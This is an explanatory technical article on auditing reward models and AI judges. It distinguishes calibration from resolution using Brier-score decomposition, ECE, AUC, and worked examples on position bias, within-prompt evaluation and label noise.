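# Separating calibration from resolution when auditing reward models and AI judges

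## What reward models and AI judges report, and two ways to be right

Large language models write far more text than people can check, so developers use other models to grade it. Some of these graders are reward models, which take a prompt and a response and output a number. Others are AI judges, which are language models asked to score a response or pick the better of two. People tend to read the resulting number as the probability that the response is correct or that a person would prefer it to an alternative.

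An audit of a reward model or AI judge compares its scores with the truth on cases where the truth is known. The scores are calibrated if they match how often responses are correct, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the responses scored 0.8 are correct. They have resolution, a term from weather forecasting, if they separate good responses from bad ones. Scores can have either property without the other.

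### Models that grade models

Reward models entered language model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic method that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. They use the reward model in place of people, who are too slow and expensive to consult at every step of training.

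These scores have uses besides training. A system can generate many responses to a question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. Developers can also discard low-scoring examples before they train on the rest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey these uses in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and explain why learned graders are useful. A simple program can compare a sum with the known answer or run tests on code, but many questions have no reference answer.

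An outcome reward model grades the whole response. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines its output for a mathematics problem as the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model grades each step of the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict whether each step was correct. To rank solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities and took the product as the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. If the right figure for each step were 0.99, the product would be 0.90, so a calibration error of 0.04 at each step becomes an error of about 0.30 for the solution.

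A process reward model can also score an unfinished solution, which makes it useful for guiding a language model step by step. In beam search, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it, the language model extends several partial solutions by one step each, the process reward model scores the extensions, and the search keeps only the few highest-scoring ones for the next round.

An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no special training. Someone prompts it with the question, the response and perhaps a rubric (a list of criteria), and it writes a verdict. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recounts that rubric-guided judges began as evaluation tools and that developers now also use them to supply training rewards. Liu and colleagues accordingly class the AI judge as a reward model, the most common of those that generate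 text. Distinguishing the two is still useful in an audit. A reward model always yields a number, and its training gives that number a definite mathematical role, whereas someone has to decide how to turn a judge's verdict into a number.

### From two rewards to a probability

A reward model often outputs a score such as 2.3 or −14 rather than a probability. What the score means depends on how developers trained the model, and the training data usually consist of pairs of responses, each labeled with the one a person preferred.

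Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. To turn people's choices into rewards they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give response A, with reward a, the strength e^a, and response B, with reward b, the strength e^b. The chance that a person prefers A is then A's share of the total strength:

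P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Divide top and bottom by e^a, and only the difference between the rewards remains:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability. It equals the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, applied to a − b. If A has a reward of 2.3 and B has 1.1, their strengths are 9.97 and 3.00, and A's share is 0.77. If the rewards were equal, the probability would be one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

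Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices more probable. In the standard loss, which *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the person chose A and 1.46 if the person chose B.

Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probability at 0.77. A reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing on its own, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that evaluators should look at calibration, downstream behaviour and accuracy on fresh comparisons, and not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Doubling both rewards widens the gap from 1.2 to 2.4 and raises the probability from 0.77 to 0.92, but A still beats B. Doubling every reward changes the model's probabilities without changing how it ranks responses, so accuracy on comparisons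 cannot show which of the two versions is calibrated.

Christiano and colleagues accounted for human error by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the 0.77 to 0.74 and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95. Under the plain formula, predictions can get arbitrarily close to certainty as the gap in rewards grows, whether or not human raters are ever that unanimous.

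### Where a judge's confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score from an AI judge is to ask for one. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prompts the model to select the better of two outputs and return its choice, an explanation, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. It works with any model that can follow instructions, but it can be nearly useless because small models often give near-maximum scores whether they are right or wrong. Some researchers ask repeatedly and average the scores, as in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which takes the mean of ten.

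A second source is the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An auditor can ask the model whether an answer is true and read off the probability of "True" as the next token. A similar method works for stated numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the ten possible first digits after "0.", weighting each by its probability and counting it as the middle of its range, so that an 8 stands for 0.85. If the model gives 60 percent to the digit 8 and 40 percent to the digit 9, the confidence is 0.89, whereas the written text would show only one of the two digits.

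*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers also infer confidence from agreement among repeated samples, partly because commercial interfaces do not always expose token probabilities. If a judge is given the same question ten times and eight of its verdicts favour response A, its confidence in A is 0.8. This measure is coarse, since with ten samples of a two-way choice the majority's share can take only six values. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always prefers longer responses will have a confidence of 1.0 even when the longer response is worse.

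The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes a text. A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most judges behind a commercial interface. Its appeal is that the activations may hold information that never reaches the written answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the activations contain signals for calibration and for stated confidence, in separate directions.

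All these methods produce a number between 0 and 1, or one that is easy to rescale to that range, but none guarantees that users can rely on it as a probability.

### The forecaster who says the same thing every day

One way to be right is to be calibrated, which means that among the cases scored p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns ten cases a confidence of 0.7 and gets seven of them right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those cases.

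Suppose it rains on 30 percent of the days in a year, and a forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30 percent of the days when she says 30 percent. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day, because they have no resolution. Resolution is the extent to which the observed frequency differs from one score value to another, and she uses only one value. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of a mailbox in which 60 percent of messages are spam. A filter that outputs 0.6 for every message is calibrated, but it can't distinguish spam from legitimate messages.

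Three measures are common in this field, and they differ in whether they reflect calibration, resolution or both. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and averages the absolute gap between mean score and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of cases. It does not measure resolution. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and it reflects both. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUC.

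Three invented forecasters cover the same 100 days, 30 of which were wet. The second and third sort the days into the same two groups: 40 days, of which 24 were wet, and 60 days, of which 6 were wet.

| Forecaster | Announced chance of rain | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 every day | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Sorts the days, accurate numbers | 0.60 on 40 days, 0.10 on 60 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 |
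| Sorts the days, inflated numbers | 0.95 on 40 days, 0.40 on 60 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.253 |

The first and second forecasters have the same ECE, and the second and third have the same AUC. The Brier score differs for all three, but the forecaster with inflated numbers scores worse than the one who knows only the base rate, even though she knows much more about the weather. Replacing her 0.95 forecasts with 0.60 and her 0.40 forecasts with 0.10 makes her record as good as the best in the table.

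### An old problem in weather forecasting

Meteorologists worked through this problem long before language models existed. When Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for the US Weather Bureau, forecasters could improve their scores by hedging, that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier's score removes that incentive because a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by announcing the probability she actually believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a rule with this property.

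Brier's paper already includes the base-rate forecaster. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best to say 0.3 each time, which scores 0.42. (That is 0.21 on today's scale, because Brier summed the errors for rain and no rain.) The ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Brier also tabulated a series of 85 forecasts with the opposite fault. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained half the time; below 20 percent, it rained 7 percent of the time. The forecasts were informative, but their scale was badly inflated, and Brier advised adjusting it. He also warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are".

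Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, made the distinction exact by splitting the Brier score into terms for the uncertainty of the events, reliability (the meteorologists' word for calibration) and resolution. A forecaster with a poor score can therefore find out which kind of failure caused it. The split became standard in forecast verification. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calls a forecaster with zero resolution "uninformed".

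### What an auditor can miss

If a model answers correctly 80 percent of the time, a judge that gives every response 0.8 will do very well on a calibration report. But its scores can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. A company that sends the lowest-scored tenth of responses to human reviewers is in effect choosing them at random, best-of-N selection also picks at random, and training on the score provides no signal for improving the model. A judge whose scores vary between 0.78 and 0.82 with no relation to correctness is hardly better, and it is harder to spot because the variation makes its scores look like real assessments.

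A reward model can also have zero calibration error without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The order of responses in a pair is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* computes ECE on a set that contains every comparison in both orders. The first response therefore wins exactly half the time. A broken reward model that gives every response the same reward outputs 0.5 for every pair, so its ECE is zero. An auditor who looked only at calibration would pass this model, but *RewardUQ* also reports accuracy, which would reveal the failure.

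An auditor needs to know whether any of these scores discriminates or only looks calibrated, because the two problems need different repairs. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert treat reliability (calibration) and resolution as independent attributes, and note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Inflated scores can therefore be rescaled, but a judge whose scores are uninformative needs new evidence. To tell which problem a judge has, an auditor must compare its scores with outcomes. This requires deciding which event the score forecasts, such as the response being correct or the judge's verdict on it being right.

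## Deciding what the score is taken to forecast

Before computing anything, an auditor has to choose the event that the score forecasts, the cases to pool and the labels to treat as the truth. These choices can decide the result. For example, the same scores can have no resolution for one event and high resolution for another.

### The better response or the right verdict

Suppose an AI judge compares pairs of responses, picks the better one in 80 percent of pairs, and always reports 80 percent confidence.

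On one reading, the 80 percent is the forecast probability of the correctness event, "the judge's verdict is right". The judge is then like the forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning. It always gives the same score, which matches its accuracy, so it is calibrated but has zero resolution.

The auditor could instead treat the score as a forecast of the outcome event, "the first response is better". A vote for the first response at 80 percent confidence becomes a forecast of 0.8, and a vote for the second becomes a forecast of 0.2. The first response wins 80 percent of the time when the forecast is 0.8 and 20 percent of the time when it is 0.2. If it wins half of all comparisons, both frequencies are 0.3 from that average, so resolution, the mean squared distance, is 0.3² = 0.09.

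| | Correctness event | Outcome event |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in use | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Variance of the event | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The Brier score is the same in both columns because the forecast misses by 0.2 when the verdict is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong, however the auditor words the question. This judge is quite useful for choosing between responses, but its confidence can't help identify doubtful verdicts for people to check because it is the same for every verdict.

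Psychologists who study human confidence have long distinguished between these events. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) use "type 1" for how well a person discriminates states of the world and "type 2" for how well the person's confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. Research on language models has adopted this distinction. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a type 1 AUC from signed confidence, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and a type 2 AUC from the raw ratings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns that the AUC for telling a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones is not the AUC usually reported in machine learning. A judge's AUC of 0.80 is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor states which event the score is taken to forecast.

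### How accuracy enters

The two resolutions differ by an amount that depends only on the judge's accuracy. To see this, group the pairs by stated confidence. Let w_g be the share of pairs in group g, a_g the fraction of verdicts in that group that are right, and a the judge's overall accuracy. For the correctness event,

RES(correctness) = Σ w_g (a_g − a)²

For the outcome event, enter every pair twice, once in each order, and flip the forecast the second time, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2. In one entry the judge's choice stands first, and the first response is better exactly when the verdict is right, which happens with frequency a_g. In the other entry the judge's choice stands second, and the first response is better with frequency 1 − a_g. Over all entries the first response wins exactly half the time. Since a_g and 1 − a_g are equally far from one half,

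RES(outcome) = Σ w_g (a_g − 0.5)²

Write a_g − 0.5 as (a_g − a) + (a − 0.5) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because a is the average of the group accuracies. This leaves

RES(outcome) = RES(correctness) + (a − 0.5)²

The derivation requires a confidence of at least 0.5 in the chosen response. Otherwise, a vote for the first response at 0.4 and a vote for the second at 0.6 would both become forecasts of 0.4 for the first response, and groups with different accuracies would merge. At exactly 0.5, the two entries for a pair merge, so the identity also assumes that verdicts at that confidence are right half the time.

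The term (a − 0.5)² is what the bare verdicts contribute, and RES(correctness) is what the confidence adds. Another judge might also be right 80 percent of the time, but state 0.95 on half the pairs, where it is right 95 percent of the time, and 0.65 on the other half, where it is right 65 percent of the time. Its confidence is useful because a reviewer who checks only the second half will find seven in eight of the errors. Yet its outcome resolution is 0.1125, not much above the 0.09 of the judge that always states 80 percent. The difference is clearer in their resolution on the correctness event, which is 0.0225 for this judge and zero for the other. An auditor who judges the confidence by the outcome event alone will mostly be measuring accuracy.

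The identity also supports Fleming and Lau's remark that nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones when all the right ones are lucky guesses. If a judge's accuracy is 50 percent, its confidence can have resolution only if the judge is wrong more often than right at some confidence level.

None of this applies to a judge that grades single responses. If 80 percent of the responses are correct and the judge calls every one correct with 80 percent confidence, the outcome event and the correctness event are the same, and resolution is zero for both.

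### When the order changes the answer

Calculating a flipped forecast from the original assumes that the model would have given that forecast if the responses had been swapped. This holds for a reward model that scores each response separately, because swapping the responses only changes the sign of the difference in rewards. The flipped entries, which *RewardUQ* also uses, are still necessary because preference data usually list the preferred response first. In data ordered that way, "the first response is better" would be true in every case without them, so resolution would be zero for any model.

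An AI judge reads both responses together, so it may favour one because of its position. For example, a judge might always pick the first response with 80 percent confidence, on a file where the better response happens to come first in 80 percent of the pairs. The judge is right 80 percent of the time and looks calibrated. If the auditor flips its forecasts on paper without rerunning it, its outcome resolution is 0.09, the same as for a judge that can tell the responses apart. If the auditor swaps the responses and reruns the judge, it picks whichever response now comes first, so its accuracy over the two runs is 50 percent and its resolution falls to zero.

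A milder bias has subtler effects. Suppose a judge always states 80 percent and sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the better response 95 times when that response comes first and 65 times when it comes second, so it is right in 160 of 200 runs. For the correctness event it looks calibrated, with zero resolution, just like an unbiased judge. But its votes for the first response are right in 95 of 130 cases (73 percent), and its votes for the second in 65 of 70 (93 percent). For the outcome event, the bias produces a calibration error of 0.009 and raises resolution from 0.090 to 0.099. The two changes cancel in the Brier score, which stays at 0.16. In general, when the two orders do not mirror each other, outcome resolution can exceed the sum in the identity but cannot fall below it.

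The auditor can restore the symmetry by averaging the forecast from one order with one minus the forecast from the other. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measure the asymmetry by adding the probabilities that the judge gives to the same position in the two orders and subtracting one. The result is zero for an unbiased judge. When they asked the small model Qwen-2.5-7B directly for its confidence, the result averaged 0.35 in absolute value, and the model preferred the same response in both orders in only half the pairs.

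Averaging over both answer orders also gives a judge that always states 80 percent a second level of confidence. Its forecast stays at 0.8 when the verdict is the same in both orders and falls to 0.5 when the verdict flips. This difference is informative. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with JudgeBench's reference answers on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs with a stable verdict, and on 47 to 51 percent of the pairs where the verdict flipped.

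How much position bias remains depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the answers did not reverse the judgment in 25 percent of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and in 76 percent for Llama3-8B-Instruct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the bias has almost disappeared in the 2026 language model judges it tested. But *BayesJudge* (2026) finds a strong preference for the second position in Claude-Haiku-4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Running a judge again with the answers swapped shows how much position bias it has, and requires no new labels.

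### Across prompts or within one

Most audits pool the scored responses and measure whether high scores go with good responses. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90 percent of responses correct, and half are hard, with 30 percent correct. A judge that recognises only difficulty gives 0.9 to every response to an easy prompt and 0.3 to every response to a hard one. It is perfectly calibrated, with a pooled resolution of 0.09 and a pooled AUC of 0.81. But it gives all responses to the same prompt the same score, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Its AUC is 0.5 when computed only from pairs of responses to the same prompt.

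Pooling is reasonable when people use the score to choose which responses to review across all prompts, because responses to hard prompts need more checking. When they use it to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, only the comparison within that prompt matters.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with stored reference scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four comparable responses, three from versions of Llama-3.3-70B and one from a larger Llama model, and GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. The correlation over all responses was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but among responses to the same prompt it was 0.27.

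Landesberg also measured how well the judge selects responses. GPT-5 recovered 21 percent of the possible gain, where zero means that its picks are no better on average than random ones and 100 percent means that they are as good as the best response available each time. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

The pooled correlation looks better because prompts differ from one another more than the responses to a single prompt do. Differences between prompts account for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. The judge and the reference largely agree on which prompts get good responses, but this agreement does not help select among responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide. Landesberg shows that if scores and quality followed a normal distribution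 and there were no ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, here 27 percent.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67 percent of same-prompt pairs. Landesberg then had the same model compare responses directly, on 7,000 pairs that also had separate scores. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery, now for the best of two, rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference preferred one response. When comparing these responses directly, the model nearly always chose one, with 78.5 percent accuracy, so it could tell apart many responses that it had scored equally.

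Coarse rounding alone does not explain the failure. When Landesberg forced the scores for 3,741 prompts onto a 20-level scale, the within-prompt correlation stayed at 0.267 and recovery at 20.7 percent. Three other datasets also showed almost no change. This test provides limited evidence because the judge's scores already took only about 20 values. A simulation in the same paper provides stronger evidence. For a fixed amount of noise in the judge, moving from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowers recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent, and even five levels leave 40.8 percent.

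A more likely cause is that judges concentrate their scores on a few values. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found an extreme case in a related public sample, where the small judge GPT-4.1-nano scored 61 percent of the responses at exactly 0.85.

Direct comparison does not reliably fix the problem either. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four responses, recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and the 79.8 percent from GPT-5's separate scores is far above the 21 percent in the main study, so recovery figures evidently do not transfer well between set-ups. The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation has held up better. Landesberg found it for all five judges in a further test on 500 prompts, with correlations ranging from 0.87 pooled and 0.70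 within prompts for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 and 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Restricting the audit to responses to the same prompt does not help if some of those responses are obviously bad. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at the hard choices. Sood's sample has the same problem. The judge tied on 23 of 49 same-prompt pairs and was right on 22 of the other 26 (85 percent). It was right on all 18 of the untied pairs that contained a deliberately unhelpful response, but on only four of the remaining eight.

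### Whose label counts as the truth

Landesberg takes the reference scores as given. In the earlier *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used GPT-5 to produce reference scores for the same five kinds of response, starting from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. If Landesberg's stored scores come from that work, as seems likely, the main result shows how well one set of GPT-5 scores predicts another and gives little evidence about agreement with people. The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlation does not depend on where the scores came from. It also appears, though smaller (0.38 against 0.30), in Landesberg's test on 512 mathematics prompts, where the answers are either right or wrong.

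Most open-ended requests have no such answer, and people disagree about which response is better. Li and colleagues define the target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response. They argue that the disagreement is not just noise, because annotators differ systematically in how they define a problem and what they value. An auditor who accepts this definition will assess the same judge differently from one who treats the majority's preference as the truth. Suppose that 80 percent of people prefer one response in every pair, and a judge always identifies that response and gives it a probability of 0.8. Measured against the choice of one random annotator, the judge is calibrated and has an outcome resolution of 0.09, the maximum possible. Measured against the majority's preference, its resolution is 0.25, and it is underconfident because it is always right but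 states only 0.8.

Such data are hard to get, as Li and colleagues' training labels illustrate. Li and colleagues trained on votes generated by Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas. To test against people, they used a dataset with three annotators per pair and took the majority vote.

Even a majority of three can miss the majority of the population. If 80 percent of people prefer response A, two or three of three random annotators will choose B about 10 percent of the time. To see what such errors do to an audit, suppose that each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the score and whatever the truth. If the event really happens with frequency q among cases with a certain score, the labels will show

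q′ = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

The base rate b changes in the same way, to b′ = e + (1 − 2e)b. Subtract one from the other, and the constant e drops out:

q′ − b′ = (1 − 2e)(q − b)

Resolution averages the square of this distance, so

measured RES = (1 − 2e)² × true RES

With e = 0.1 the factor is 0.8² = 0.64, so the measured resolution is only 64 percent of the actual resolution. The judge that is right 80 percent of the time appears to be right 74 percent of the time, and its outcome resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.0576. A single annotator in the 80/20 example has an error rate of 0.2 relative to the majority, which reduces the resolution to 36 percent of 0.25, the 0.09 found above.

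Label error also makes a calibrated judge look overconfident. When the judge gives 0.9 and the event happens 90 percent of the time, labels with 10 percent error will record it as happening only 82 percent of the time. Recalibrating to these labels would train the judge to predict the annotators' mistakes along with the truth.

If the label error rate e is known, dividing the measured resolution by (1 − 2e)² recovers the true resolution. One way to estimate e is to label some cases twice. Two annotators who err independently at a rate of 0.1 will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of cases. If errors are more common in one direction, as when a test suite misses bugs but rarely fails a working program, the factor becomes (1 − e₁ − e₀)², where e₁ is the error rate when the event happened and e₀ the rate when it did not. Because the factor is the same for every judge tested on the same labels,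 these errors do not change which judge has the higher resolution.

This changes when the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response, and the longer response is better in 60 percent of pairs. Its outcome resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Suppose the annotators also favour longer responses, and wrongly choose them in half of the pairs where the shorter one is better. Their labels are then wrong in 20 percent of all pairs. If those errors were independent, they would shrink the measured resolution to about a third of its true value. Instead, the labels agree with the judge 80 percent of the time, and the measured resolution is 0.09, nine times the true value. Labelling cases twice will not expose this if both annotators share the preference. The risk is greatest when the labels come from a model closely related to the judge.

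## Computing calibration error and resolution

Once the event is chosen and the labels are collected, an auditor can compute calibration error and resolution from a table of scores and outcomes. Suppose a model has written 1,000 responses, half of them correct, and two AI judges have estimated the probability that each response is correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, each judge uses only two distinct scores.

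| Judge | Score | Responses | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 500 | 225 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.55 | 500 | 275 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.05 | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |

Judge A's scores match the frequencies exactly, but a response with a high score is only slightly more likely to be correct than one with a low score. Judge B is overconfident in both directions, but its high-scored responses are correct four times as often as its low-scored ones, so B is much better for picking out good responses.

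### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a judge scores N responses and uses K different scores. It gives the score p_k to n_k responses, and a fraction f_k of those responses are correct. The base rate b is the fraction correct among all N. For each response, the outcome y is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not, and the Brier score is the mean of (p − y)². The decomposition that Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* then reads

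Brier = REL − RES + UNC

where

REL = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − f_k)²

RES = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − b)²

UNC = b(1 − b)

and the sums run over the K scores. REL is the calibration error, the mean squared gap between score and frequency. The abbreviation comes from the forecasters' word "reliability", although a larger value means less reliable scores. RES is the resolution, the mean squared distance of the frequencies from the base rate, and it has a minus sign because it lowers the Brier score. UNC is the variance of the outcomes. It depends only on the responses, and Zhu and Ebert stress that it has nothing to do with the quality of the forecasts.

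Judge A's scores match its frequencies, which are both 0.05 from the base rate of 0.50. Judge B's scores are 0.15 from its frequencies, which are both 0.30 from the base rate. Squaring the distances between scores and frequencies gives the calibration error below, and squaring the distances from the base rate gives the resolution. The last row shows Judge B after recalibration, which replaces its scores of 0.05 and 0.95 with 0.20 and 0.80.

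| | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| Judge B | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | 0.15 |
| Judge B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |

Direct calculation gives the same Brier score for B. B's score differs from the outcome by 0.05 for 800 responses and by 0.95 for the other 200, so the mean squared difference is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825.

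Murphy's derivation was long, and Siegert describes it as involving repeated solving of quadratic equations and geometrical arguments. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a much shorter proof. It twice uses the fact that the differences f_k − y average zero among the responses with score p_k, because f_k is the average outcome for those responses.

Take any constant c and write c − y as (c − f_k) + (f_k − y). Square this and average over the group. The cross term is 2(c − f_k) times the average of f_k − y, which is zero. The average of (f_k − y)² is the variance of outcomes that are 1 with frequency f_k, which is f_k(1 − f_k). So within the group,

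mean of (c − y)² = (c − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

Now set c = p_k and average over all the groups. The left side becomes the Brier score and the first term on the right becomes REL. Let V stand for the average of f_k(1 − f_k):

Brier = REL + V

Then set c = b instead. The left side becomes the variance of all the outcomes, which is UNC, and the first term on the right becomes RES:

UNC = RES + V

The second equation gives V = UNC − RES, and putting that into the first completes the proof.

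V is the Brier score the judge would get if we replaced each of its scores with the frequency observed at that score. Siegert uses this to define the terms as differences between Brier scores. REL is how much the Brier score falls when the judge is recalibrated, and RES is how much lower the recalibrated judge's Brier score is than that of a judge that always states the base rate. For Judge B, REL is 0.1825 − 0.16 = 0.0225 and RES is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Recalibration leaves Judge A's Brier score at 0.2475. V may not be due entirely to chance, because it includes any grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to responses that information in the input could distinguish.

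The formulas work only if scores repeat. If all 1,000 scores were different, each group would hold a single response, every f_k would be 0 or 1, and RES would equal UNC for any judge. Auditors therefore sort fine-grained scores into bins first, which introduces its own estimation errors.

### Why ECE misses resolution

In the same notation,

ECE = Σ (n_k/N)|p_k − f_k|

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as the mean absolute analogue of the calibration term. An auditor who ranks the two judges by ECE will choose A, which scores 0, over B, which scores 0.15, although B is far better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

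The base rate b does not appear in the formula, and the frequencies matter only through their distance from the scores. ECE is therefore zero whenever every score equals its frequency, whether the frequencies are all the same or lie at the extremes of 0 and 1. On these 1,000 responses, four judges have an ECE of zero but different resolutions: a judge that always gives 0.50 (0), Judge A (0.0025), the recalibrated Judge B (0.09) and a judge that is never wrong (0.25). Replacing all of B's original scores with 0.50 would improve its ECE from 0.15 to 0, but the scores would no longer distinguish between responses.

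REL has the same limitation as ECE, but it gives more weight to large gaps because it squares them. If every score is off by 0.05, ECE is 0.05 and REL is 0.0025. If one score in ten is off by 0.50 and the rest are exact, ECE is still 0.05, but REL is 0.025, ten times as large as before.

An even cruder check compares the average score with the base rate. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call agreement between the two "global balance" and point out that it is a weaker condition than calibration. Judge B is overconfident but passes this check because its scores average exactly 0.50, which is the base rate.

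### Why the Brier score is not enough either

The Brier score favours B, but it doesn't distinguish calibration error from low resolution. Suppose a third, calibrated judge gives 0.24 to half the responses and 0.76 to the other half. Its resolution is 0.26² = 0.0676 and its Brier score is 0.1824, practically the same as B's 0.1825. Recalibration would improve B's Brier score, but the third judge is already calibrated, so no adjustment of its two scores would help.

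The Brier score can make bare verdicts look worse than they are. For a judge that gives only 0 or 1, the squared error is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the Brier score equals the error rate, as Prati and Johari note. If such a judge accepts half the responses and is right three times in four on both halves, its Brier score is 0.25. A judge that always gives 0.50 also scores 0.25. The first judge's verdicts have a resolution of 0.0625, but an equal calibration error cancels it in the score.

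When two judges score the same responses, UNC is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. Judge B gains 0.0875 over Judge A from better resolution and loses 0.0225 from worse calibration, for a net lead of 0.065. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasting agents with prediction markets, similarly splits an agent's lead over the market into a gain in resolution and a difference in calibration error. Market prices tend to be close to calibrated, so to beat them an agent needs an advantage in resolution larger than its own calibration error.

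Brier scores from different sets of responses are much harder to compare. If 95 percent of responses are correct, UNC is only 0.0475, and a judge that gives 0.95 to everything has no resolution but still gets a Brier score of 0.0475, less than a third of Judge B's score after recalibration. Forecasters correct for this by measuring skill, the improvement over a reference forecast. The website *Forecast verification* notes that some forecasts are more accurate simply because the weather is easier to predict. With the base rate as the reference, skill is (RES − REL)/UNC, which is 0.01 for Judge A, 0.27 for Judge B and zero for the judge that gives 0.95 to everything.

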